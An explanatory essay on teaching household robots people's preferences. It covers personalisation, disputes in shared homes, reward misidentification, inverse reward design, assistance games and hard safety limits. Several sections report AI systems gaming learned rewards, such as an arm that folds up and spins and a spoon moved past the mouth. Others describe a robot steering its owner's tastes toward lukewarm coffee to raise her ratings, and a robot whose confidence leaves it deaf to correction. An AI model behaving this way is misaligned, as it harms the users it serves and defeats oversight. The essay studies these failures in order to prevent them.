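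On the hopping body, the researchers also varied the number of labels. With 10 to 50 per user, PREC generally did much better than both the single policy and the separate policies, although the single policy did as well or better for the worst-off users when labels were scarce. With 500 labels per user, the separate policies had the highest mean and geometric mean. If each label takes ten seconds, a user would spend about eight minutes giving 50 labels and nearly an hour and a half giving 500.

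No real people or robots took part in these tests. The scripted users all judged clips by the same three features, so none of them had a wish like Paul's about wet wheels on the rug. All 30 also took part in the training, so the tests don't show how well PREC would place a new customer. The researchers plan to try PREC with real preferences and physical robots.

### Placing a new user with a few answers

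PREC gives everyone in a group the same policy. Other methods place each user at their own point in a space of possible tastes and adjust the robot's behaviour to match.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues represent each user by a short list of numbers, z. One neural network takes a few of the user's comparisons as input and estimates z, with a margin of error. A second network uses z to score behaviour, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into predicted choices.

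The two networks learn together from many users' comparisons. Training favours values of z that predict each user's other answers, and penalises values that stray too far from a standard bell curve. The program then draws many values of z from that curve and trains one policy to behave well for all of them. When Paul buys a robot, he answers some questions, the first network estimates his z, and the policy adapts without further training. The robot also uses the estimate's margin of error to help decide what to ask him next.

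It is hard to infer from comparisons how large the rewards should be. Suppose two users always prefer the detour, and the program learns that it beats the direct route by 10 points for one and by 50 for the other. With either gap, the program predicts that the user will choose the detour more than 99.99 percent of the time. But the second user will have far more influence on a single policy trained on both rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. They report that the method learned accurate rewards and improved personalisation in three simulated robot tasks.

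Barreto and colleagues return to the simpler weighted sum. Their program learns the features from many people's comparisons, so engineers don't have to list them. For a new user, it keeps those features and learns only the weights, which takes few answers. If enough other customers dislike wet wheels on rugs, the program may learn a feature for it, and Paul only has to teach it how much he minds. If he is the only one who minds, the feature will probably be missing.

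Their bound also suggests how to collect the training data. When m people give n answers each, the main part of the possible error is proportional to

√[(V_within / n + V_between) / m]

V_within measures how much the model's errors vary between one person's answers, and V_between measures how much they vary from person to person. Suppose both equal 1 and the manufacturer can collect 1,000 answers. The formula gives 0.32 with 10 people, 0.10 with 100 people, and 0.04 with 1,000 people answering once each. More answers from the same ten people would leave it at about 0.32, because those ten may not be typical. But a program that has to learn how people differ needs more than one answer from each, so a manufacturer would probably want a few answers from as many people as possible.

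*PAL* describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In one version, each user has an ideal point, and behaviour scores higher the closer it is to that point. Suppose the hurried prototype prefers the cup to pass 10 centimetres from the laptop and the careful one prefers 60. If Paul is 20 percent hurried and 80 percent careful, his ideal is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 centimetres. Unlike a weighted sum of time and distance, an ideal point can express "far enough, but no farther". But a mixture always lies between the prototypes, so in this example PAL could not represent someone who wants 80 centimetres.

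Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of online posts, where a majority of users preferred long summaries and a minority preferred short ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted their choices with 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 92.8 percent for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method was only about 55 percent accurate for new users. The preferences in this test depended only on length, so ten comparisons may predict real tastes less accurately. Neither this work nor that of Barreto and colleagues involved a robot, since PAL was tested on text and images and Barreto and colleagues tested their model on language models.

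In the PREC tests, a version of Poddar and colleagues' method did worse than PREC. This may be due more to the test conditions than to the method. The tests had only 30 users, very few for learning how people differ, and PREC had to rebuild the method to work with good and bad labels. A manufacturer with thousands of customers, each giving a few dozen answers, would be much better placed to use it. Placing users individually should also help most when tastes vary smoothly, because there are then no natural groups to find.

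Testing is still a problem, because a policy that adapts to any value of z can behave in endlessly many ways. The manufacturer could test a sample of values, or allow only a limited set of them, which would be much like sorting users into groups again.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proposes one shared model with a separate written memory for each user. The robot looks up the user's preferences before it acts and asks if it finds nothing relevant. If the user corrects it afterwards, it updates the memory. In the paper's example, Kate first says that she likes Coke, then that she prefers tea when sleepy, and later coffee. Asking beforehand would not have caught either change, because the robot already had a relevant preference stored and so would not have asked.

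Users and engineers can read such a memory, and nobody has to train a new policy when it changes. But the shared model has to act on what the memory contains. Kate's preferences are about which drink to bring. π0.5 mostly ignored preferences about how to move, and storing them in memory would not change that.

### Several people, one robot

Even a perfect policy for each user doesn't settle what a robot should do in a home they share. The robot could store separate policies for Ines and Paul and use the one for whoever it is serving. This would work for folding their shirts but not for carrying Ines's coffee, because the route she likes passes close to Paul's laptop.

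Some decisions can't be divided between people, such as where an idle robot waits. Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*. Their participants were 84 employees of a technology company who had lived with Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot, for at least two weeks. Each participant marked good and bad parking areas on a floor plan of their home. A neural network then learned to rate any spot from the walls, furniture and free floor in a 3.2-metre-wide square around it.

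The researchers compared this shared model with a rule that keeps the robot out of walking paths. The model predicted people's ratings of spots significantly better than the rule did (p < 0.001). It was also better at picking a spot in each room, though the effect was small (p < 0.05). The spots it chose scored 0.57 on average. The best possible average was about 0.65, because some rooms had no good spot. The model had learned, for example, that people dislike a robot parked in a hallway even when there is room to walk past.

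The shared model could not account for all the differences between people. Some participants wanted Astro against a wall, where nobody would trip over it, while others wanted it in the open, where they could see it. Bryant and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from taste and how much from features of the homes that the maps didn't show. Showing people floor plans may also affect their answers. An earlier study by Bryant, Etiene and colleagues, *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*, found that people judged parking spots notably differently when they saw detailed 3D images instead of flat maps.

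Only one person marked each floor plan, so the study can't show what happens when one partner wants the robot by the wall and the other wants it in view. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that there has been little research on robots that decide for themselves between users' competing preferences.

If a household settles disagreements by voting, two people who disagree will always tie, and in a household of three the same person may lose every time. Averaging rewards exaggeration. If Ines wants the cup to pass 10 centimetres from the laptop and Paul wants 60, the average is 35, but Paul can get his 60 by asking for 110. With a third person who wants 40, the robot could instead use the middle value, 40, which Paul couldn't raise by asking for more.

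Taking turns seems fair when the stakes are similar, as when the robot parks by the wall one week and in the open the next. It is a poor way to protect a laptop, because if the robot ruins it by taking Ines's route on Monday, letting Paul choose the route on Tuesday won't help him.

Civit and colleagues propose that the robot weigh people's reasons. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, and can support or attack other arguments. If E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, and τ is its starting strength, its final strength is

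- τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive
- τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Suppose the detour and the direct route both start with a strength of 0.5. Paul's argument that a spill would ruin his laptop has a strength of 0.8. It supports the detour and attacks the direct route. Ines's argument that her coffee will get cold has a strength of 0.6 and does the opposite. For the detour, E = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the detour's strength rises to 0.52. The direct route's strength falls to 0.48, and the robot takes the detour.

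If the robot then sees that Paul has put the laptop away in a drawer, this observation attacks his argument with a strength of 1 and cuts the argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.4. The direct route now scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.48. The robot can explain its decision, and neither Ines nor Paul had to change their mind. But someone has to choose the starting strengths, and that choice largely determines whose preference prevails. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that mediates between a caregiver and the person they care for, and show how different starting strengths change the outcome. Their case study can't show whether either person would accept the result.

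A robot could also weigh people's preferences according to their role. Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, summarises a study in which 90 students in Mexico explained what they would find appropriate for a robot to do in a home. Their judgments depended on roles, relationships and personal boundaries, and could differ between a robot's primary and secondary users, so simple social rules would miss much of what they considered appropriate.

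A robot has to decide who has a say before it can weigh people's preferences. *COMMET* (2025) covers cases where a second person gives the robot an order while it is working for its user. The system shows a language model five examples of the user's past choices and has it pick the option the user would prefer. The second person's wishes matter only as far as the user cares about them. The benchmark *RobotValues* (2026) has a broader rule, under which its scenarios include anyone materially affected by the robot's immediate decision but leave out people who merely live in the home. By that logic, a guest asleep on the sofa should have a say in whether the robot vacuums, but a resident who is at work should not.

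A guest has probably never taught the robot anything, so the robot has to use a default. *GRACE* (2024) suggests that common sense can supply some defaults, such as leaving certain chores until the guests have gone. Common sense doesn't help when residents disagree. In a home with small children, one adult may want the robot to carry only light things for safety, while another wants it to carry several heavy ones at once to save time.

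A robot shouldn't always act on a child's preferences. In one episode of *LUDIUS*, a benchmark by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a young child called Lily mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. To pass, the robot has to move the cup, because if it only refused, the wine would still be within her reach.

*LUDIUS* simulates six weeks of household life, with language models playing the residents. All the leading models that Kim and colleagues tested had their lowest success rates on a set of 100 episodes about requests that affect several people, and they did especially badly when they had to reconcile competing requests. Yet these conflicts were easier than many real ones, because the researchers designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. There may be no such outcome for Ines and Paul, who both have reasonable wishes about the coffee.

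## Why can a reward that fits every lesson still produce the wrong behaviour?

Suppose Paul lives alone, so his robot has only his wishes to learn. He answers every question correctly, and the robot learns a reward function that agrees with all his answers. The robot may still do something he would never have chosen, because his lessons cover only a few dozen situations and the reward function also has to score all the others.

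### When the vase moves

Suppose Paul wants the robot to keep clear of a vase, which stands by the window in every lesson. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of its distances from the vase and the window. These distances are always equal during the lessons, so only the total of the two weights affects the reward. If Paul's answers show that the total is 2, weights of (2, 0), meaning "avoid the vase", fit as well as (0, 2), meaning "avoid the window". Weights of (5, −3) fit equally well, but would pull the robot towards the window once the vase is gone.

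Then Paul moves the vase to the low table. One route now passes 10 centimetres from the vase and 3 metres from the window. Another passes 60 centimetres from the vase and 2.5 metres from the window. With weights of (2, 0), the routes score 2 and 12, so the robot takes the second and stays well clear of the vase. With (0, 2), they score 60 and 50, so it takes the first and passes close to the vase. More lessons with the vase by the window, however many, would not have distinguished between the two sets of weights.

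A reward is only *partially identifiable* when several rewards fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. Comparisons between complete runs don't constrain the reward for events that can't occur in the training home, so if that home has no rug, the learned reward for crossing one could take any value.

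Comparisons also can't detect *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for reaching a place and takes it back when the robot leaves:

new R(s, a, s′) = old R(s, a, s′) + γB(s′) − B(s)

Here the robot takes action a in state s and ends up in s′, B(s) is the bonus attached to a state, and γ is the discount rate, which makes each later step count less. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 10 for the hall, entering the hall adds 9 points. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. This ambiguity is harmless as long as γ is right, because the ranking of complete runs stays the same.

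Demonstrations leave a more worrying gap. They can reveal how good an action is on average, but not how that average divides among the action's possible outcomes. Suppose a fast carry spills coffee 10 percent of the time, and Paul's demonstrations imply an average score of −1 for it. All three of these rewards fit:

| Score for a spill | Score for no spill | Average if 10% of carries spill | Average if 50% spill |
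|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

If Paul buys wider cups that spill half the time, the last reward makes a fast carry attractive because it spills. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new home, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can have any average value. The proof applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, such as a penalty for spills.

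Their paper also contains the best reply. If the home never changes, most of this ambiguity does no harm, because every reward that fits leads to equally good behaviour. Combining different kinds of lesson can also reduce the ambiguity. One comparison between a run with a spill and a run without would rule out the last row of the table. Lessons in several homes narrow the possibilities further, and Paul could get some of the same benefit by moving the vase between lessons. But to think of doing that, he would have to suspect that the robot might confuse the vase with the window, and most people would have no reason to.

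### Good marks on the wrong test

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for learning a reward from a coincidence like the vase and the window. It cites a related failure from a video game in which the coin was always on the right. The program learned to run right, whether or not that led to the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough test with simulated robots. A program answered 52,326 comparisons per task according to a known "true" reward, and a neural network learned a reward from the answers. The researchers then checked the network on comparisons between new runs. They also trained one robot with the learned reward and, for reference, another with the true reward.

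| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A manufacturer that tested these rewards only on new answers would probably have approved all three. The 52,326 answers are also less impressive than they look, since 324 runs can form exactly that many pairs.

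In nearly all of the feeding robot's training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network should have learned to reward a smaller distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a lower *signed* difference, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The two rewards agree as long as the spoon stays in front, but under the learned reward the robot could score higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

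Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needed. The scratching robot didn't learn its task even with more answers, a larger network, error-free answers and no irrelevant inputs. Its performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had taken place. More data therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem, though better-chosen data might.

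### A wish the robot has no feature for

The robot with the vase at least had the right feature on its list. If the list lacks what Paul cares about, the learning program can only fit his behaviour using the features it has.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had 12 people guide a JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. They had to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot's features included distance to the laptop and to the table, but not to a person. From one starting position, some participants' paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. From such a path, the program inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

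Keeping several candidate rewards in play doesn't prevent this. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a program of the usual kind works out which candidate is most likely to be right and never considers that all of them may be wrong. Their remedy is to estimate how well even the best candidate explains what the person did:

P(behaviour | w, β) ∝ exp(β × R(behaviour))

In most methods β is a fixed number that says how consistently people follow their preferences. Bobu and colleagues let the program estimate it together with the weights. The estimate is high if the behaviour makes sense under some candidate reward, and low if it looks random under all of them. A low β suggests that something is missing from the list.

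For corrections, the program scales each update by its estimate of the chance that it understands the push, so a push it gives a 20 percent chance changes the weights only a fifth as much as usual. Another 12 people tested this by correcting the arm while it carried a cup. When the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour with the new method than with the old one (p = 0.001), and when it had the feature, the methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), though they didn't find that the robot understood them any better. This is to be expected, since the method stops the robot from learning something false but can't teach it what the person wanted. For that it needs a new feature, which might come from the user's words, as in FLEX, or from rankings of videos, as in Tian and colleagues'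 work.

The check can miss problems, because the program rated the paths that avoided both body and laptop as perfectly sensible. It can also raise false alarms. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the formula gave the highest score to dropping to table height at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

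Tien and colleagues measured how much one missing feature can reduce a robot's success. When the network could sense the food on the spoon, the feeding robot succeeded 97.3 percent of the time. When it couldn't, success fell to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited senses but the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, so sensing the food was necessary only for learning what the person cared about, not for feeding them. The 97.3 percent is well above the 60.3 percent in the paper's main test, which suggests the results depend heavily on details of the training.

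### A wrong model of the teacher

Every method that infers a reward also assumes something about how people act on their wishes, usually that they are noisily rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when this is false. In their simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which did fairly little if the program modelled it correctly. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead doesn't notice a large reward further off and settles for a small one nearby. A program that assumes the person saw both will infer that the large reward is hardly better than the small one.

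No model of people will ever be perfect, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. This person has a slight bias towards precisely the actions in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues note that real biases are unlikely to match the data so closely.

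They also proved a reassuring result, which holds under a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model error is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the person's behaviour points to one reward over others. If c = 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average. If c = 0.01, the bound is 2, which may guarantee very little. Roughly, the condition is that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this plausible condition fails.

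They then collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the program's model of these people more accurate, its estimate of the reward steadily improved. But the reward had only one unknown, the position of the pad, and most household preferences have more.

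Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dispute the reassuring result. They object, among other things, to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart yet produce opposite behaviour. They instead compare how two rewards rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the usual models of people provide no useful guarantee if they are even slightly wrong about a person's discount rate or about how the world responds to actions. However small the mistake, the error in the reward can reach 0.5, at which point the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

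Suppose the hall bonus is 1,000 and Paul's discount rate is 0.9. Entering the hall adds 900 points and leaving it subtracts 900, so the bonus has no effect on what he does. If the program assumes a rate of 0.89, it calculates +900 and −890, so going through the hall appears to be worth 10 points. A larger bonus would make this discrepancy larger, and nothing in Paul's behaviour limits the size of the bonus.

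The proof describes a worst case and gives no reason to think that people have enormous hidden bonuses for entering halls. A weighted sum of time and distance couldn't express such a bonus. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, but only if the true reward stays among them. A short list of features rules out strange rewards but is more likely to leave out something Paul cares about. A neural network can represent nearly anything he might want, but also many things he doesn't. A wrong assumption about how consistently people choose is less of a problem, because with unlimited data it does not affect which policies the learned reward favours.

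My hall example involves demonstrations, but flawed answers to comparisons can do damage that is just as hard to see. Tien and colleagues simulated a teacher who skips a question when both runs are poor. The learned reward predicted new answers at least as well as one learned from a perfect teacher, but the robot trained on it did far worse. Skipping had done little harm in the B-Pref tests. One possible reason for the difference is that PEBBLE keeps collecting answers about the robot's latest behaviour, while Tien and colleagues' network learned from a fixed set of runs.

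### What a powerful search will find

A learned reward can be right about almost everything and still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes, and its reward correctly scores 995 of them between 0 and 10 but wrongly gives 20 to the other five, which are bizarre. Only about 1 percent of pairs include a bizarre route, so the reward will do very well on randomly chosen comparisons. But a planner that maximises the reward will pick a bizarre route every time.

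*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions the textbook case of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. Paul's hand-written weights had the same weakness when they sent his coffee creeping around the edge of the room.

In one simulated example, a robot arm was trained to reach using a learned reward. In the runs used to learn that reward, fast movement went with slightly higher rewards. The arm learned to fold up and spin, moving far faster than in any of those runs.

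| Task | Learned score, robot trained on learned reward | Learned score, robot trained on true reward | True score, robot trained on learned reward | True score, robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The useless robots scored higher on the learned reward than the competent ones on every task. The training had therefore worked as intended, and the reward was at fault. Some networks in the paper predicted over 99 percent of new answers correctly and still produced poor behaviour.

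As a defence, Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training runs. Performance got worse, because the program that measured the straying was itself learned and the robot could exploit that too. They suspect that other versions of the penalty could work.

Another defence is to show the network examples of failure, as ReWiND did in 2025 by using rewound videos to teach progress scoring. People can also correct the standard after watching the results, as Physical Intelligence's researchers did that year with the collars of folded T-shirts. Paul could likewise reject a spinning arm the first time he saw one. However, the robot has to produce the bad behaviour before anyone can object to it, which is harmless in simulation but could do serious damage in a kitchen.

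### When people change, or the robot changes them

Paul may have asked for wide detours because the robot once spilled coffee on his keyboard. After a year without a spill, he might prefer a shorter route that keeps his coffee hot. His old answers were correct when he gave them, but they would no longer describe what he wants. The robot itself can also cause a version of this problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a reward inferred from people's behaviour in one environment may no longer apply once the robot has changed that environment.

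A robot can also change a person's preferences. Suppose Ines rates her coffee every week. Hot coffee is hard to deliver on time, so the robot can earn only 6 points a week for it. Lukewarm coffee earns 3 points a week for the first two weeks, then 8 a week once she gets used to it. Over ten weeks, hot coffee earns 60 points and lukewarm coffee earns 2 × 3 + 8 × 8 = 70. A robot that maximises her total ratings will therefore serve lukewarm coffee until she stops minding, even though ten weeks of it would earn only 30 points by her original taste.

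This can happen without anyone programming the robot to manipulate Ines. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing its user. A shorter planning horizon is a partial remedy. If Ines's robot looked only four weeks ahead, hot coffee would score higher, by 24 points to 22. But a robot with a short horizon will also neglect slow projects she would welcome, such as gradually reorganising her kitchen.

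Choosing what the robot should aim for is hard because Ines's tastes can change. If it always follows her original taste, it will ignore her when she changes her mind, but if it follows her latest taste, it can earn more reward by influencing what she likes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. Their analysis is theoretical, so how strongly a household robot could shift its owner's tastes is still unknown.

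### Treating a written reward as evidence

The main proposed remedy is a robot that never takes its reward as final. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. In *inverse reward design*, the program treats the written reward as a clue to what the engineer wanted, and takes into account the setting the engineer had in mind:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w · Φ̄)

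Φ̄ is the list of average feature values that the written reward produces in the training setting. An engineer is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by the engineer's true standards *in the places the engineer considered*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a manufacturer tests its robot only in homes without rugs. Weights of −5, 0 and 5 for crossing a rug with wet wheels would all have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so all three remain equally likely. In Paul's flat, crossing the rug takes 10 seconds and going round it takes 14, and the robot loses one point per second. The average of the three weights is 0, so a robot that uses the average scores crossing at −10 and going round at −14, and it crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. With a weight of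 −5, crossing would score −15, so the robot goes round.

Inverse reward design was tested in a simulated grid world. The engineer's reward covered dirt, grass and the target, but the robot then faced a map that was 5 percent lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no feature for lava and received only raw sensor readings. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify the ground as one of the familiar types, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

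Planning for the worst case is sensitive to seemingly trivial choices, such as how a feature is numbered. Suppose the feature for the rug is 0 when the robot crosses it and −1 when it goes round, instead of 1 and 0. The facts are the same, but crossing now scores −10 whatever the weight is, and going round could score as low as −19, so the robot drives over the rug. To avoid this, the program has to measure rewards relative to some reference. The researchers tried several references, and typical behaviour from the training setting worked best.

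The method also makes a robot avoid pleasant surprises. If Paul lays down a mat for the robot's wheels, it will drive round that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to ask follow-up questions, but they didn't test this. No real engineers or users took part in the experiments.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same space and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot's best strategy is therefore to watch, ask when an answer is worth the trouble, and take corrections seriously, because all of these help it learn what the person wants.

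*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes a further advantage of assistance games over training on people's ratings. A robot trained on ratings can gain by fooling the rater, but in an assistance game it gains nothing by fooling the person, because its score depends on what the person really wants. This doesn't fully solve the problem of Ines's coffee. If θ can change and the robot's score depends on θ's later values, the robot again has a reason to change θ.

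For years these games could be solved only in tiny examples, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues solved one with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft but hasn't seen the plan. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 200 to 158. It also significantly shortened real players' work, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built some walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

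*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for a repeated version of the game and guarantees that the pair's total reward approaches a fixed fraction of the best they could have achieved. Computation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but modelling the person is still a problem. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may help its simulated partner but fail with real people.

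Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that a person can correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot take turns, and two blocks are already stacked. The person may want an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. Or they may want another shape, for which the next block has to go at the side. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that assumes people simply work towards their goal raises the probability of the other shape from b to at most

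2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 25 percent, it rises to only 40 percent, and the robot finishes the L. Placing the block on top would also lead to an L. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, the person's next block can't stop it from building an L, wherever they place it.

The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose their actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning is enough when each goal has an action that singles it out. Other researchers worry that this could backfire with people who aren't trying to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

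### Uncertain about the wrong candidates

Both remedies work only if the true reward is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say so directly about inverse reward design, and the same is true of the block-building robot, which considers only two shapes.

Suppose Paul sits next to his laptop and keeps pushing the cup away because he is afraid of being scalded. The robot has no feature for distance to a person. It considers two explanations, that Paul wants to protect the laptop or that he doesn't care about clearance. Each push has a probability of 80 percent under the first and 20 percent under the second. If both start out equally likely, the odds after five pushes are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, so the robot assigns a 99.9 percent probability to Paul wanting to protect his laptop.

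At that point, Paul's corrections have removed the uncertainty that was supposed to protect him, so the robot has no reason to ask. A question about the laptop would give it almost no new information, and it calculates that the risk of a mistake is tiny. If Paul then takes the laptop to another room, the robot will carry the hot coffee over his lap.

A false answer can also eliminate the true reward from the list of candidates. The error allowance in Xie and colleagues' method reduces that risk, but it can't help if the true reward was never on the list.

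A larger set of candidates helps only if it covers the kind of preference the user has. In Minecraft, all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are finished houses, and the assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. None of those goals can represent a player's wish that the assistant work on the roof last or stay out of the way. Most of Paul's wishes about his coffee are of this kind.

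*The Specification Trap* raises the deeper objection that a person may not have a reward function at all. Paul may have no settled view on how much delay a further 10 centimetres of clearance is worth until the robot asks him, and his answer may depend on how it asks. In that case, no candidate reward function is the right one. The guarantees assume that he has a fixed answer, though a robot could still serve him reasonably well without one by treating its estimate as provisional.

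The confidence check of Bobu and colleagues is the most direct response, because it tests whether any of the candidates fits. It wouldn't have helped during Paul's first five pushes, which the laptop explained well. It could help with the sixth if Paul pushes the cup away when there is no laptop in the room. Neither candidate would explain that push, so the robot would have grounds to stop and ask what it is missing. If a flexible neural network replaced the two candidates, some reward would probably fit the sixth push as well. Bobu and colleagues expect such a robot would need many more lessons, in more varied situations, before it could tell that it had misunderstood.

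## What should users be unable to change, and who checks a robot that keeps learning?

A robot may carry hot coffee over Paul's lap because it misreads him, but it can also hurt people when it understands him perfectly. If he teaches it to hurry, it may knock over a visiting toddler as it rounds a corner. If he teaches it to fill his soup bowl to the brim, the soup may spill and scald a guest. Paul would mean no harm, but a few people will deliberately try to make a robot injure somebody or damage property. Manufacturers therefore have to decide which parts of a robot's behaviour users can't change by teaching it.

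### A limit is not a large penalty

In the usual design, the user's preferences choose only among behaviours that pass fixed limits:

maximise w · Φ(ξ), subject to force ≤ F, speed ≤ V, distance from people ≥ D, and no prohibited act

The user's lessons set the weights w. The manufacturer sets F, V, D and the list of prohibited acts, and the learning program can't alter them. A robot that runs on a VLA may have no explicit reward to maximise, but a separate controller can still check each command before it reaches the motors. Such limits are standard for factory robots that work near people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of an earlier specification on limiting force and monitoring speed and separation, according to *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* in the newsletter Autonomous Intelligence.

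A manufacturer could instead treat safety as one more feature with a large weight. Suppose a toddler is sitting on the floor between the kitchen and the sofa. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes 20 centimetres from the child, while the detour takes 18. The manufacturer has set a penalty of 100 points for passing that close.

| How much Ines minds waiting | Direct route | Detour | Robot's choice with a penalty | Robot's choice with a 50 cm limit |
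|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per second | −10 − 100 = −110 | −18 | Detour | Detour |
| 15 points per second | −150 − 100 = −250 | −270 | Direct | Detour |

Once Ines has taught the robot that saving a second is worth more than 12.5 points, the eight seconds saved by the direct route outweigh the penalty. The limit removes that route from the candidates, so its score doesn't matter.

Raising the penalty to a million points would protect the toddler from any plausible impatience. But a one in 10,000 chance of passing too close would then lower a route's score by 100 points on average, and the robot might barely move while a child was in the room. A limit avoids this only because somebody has decided how close is too close and how sure the robot must be. If no route meets the limit, the robot has to stop and explain why.

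Limits also cover only what the robot can sense. If its camera mistakes the toddler for a cushion, the direct route will pass the check. A robot searching for the highest reward tends to find such gaps. Letting users make limits stricter is usually harmless, though a robot that must stay a metre away from everyone can't help someone who has fallen.

### Rules in plain language

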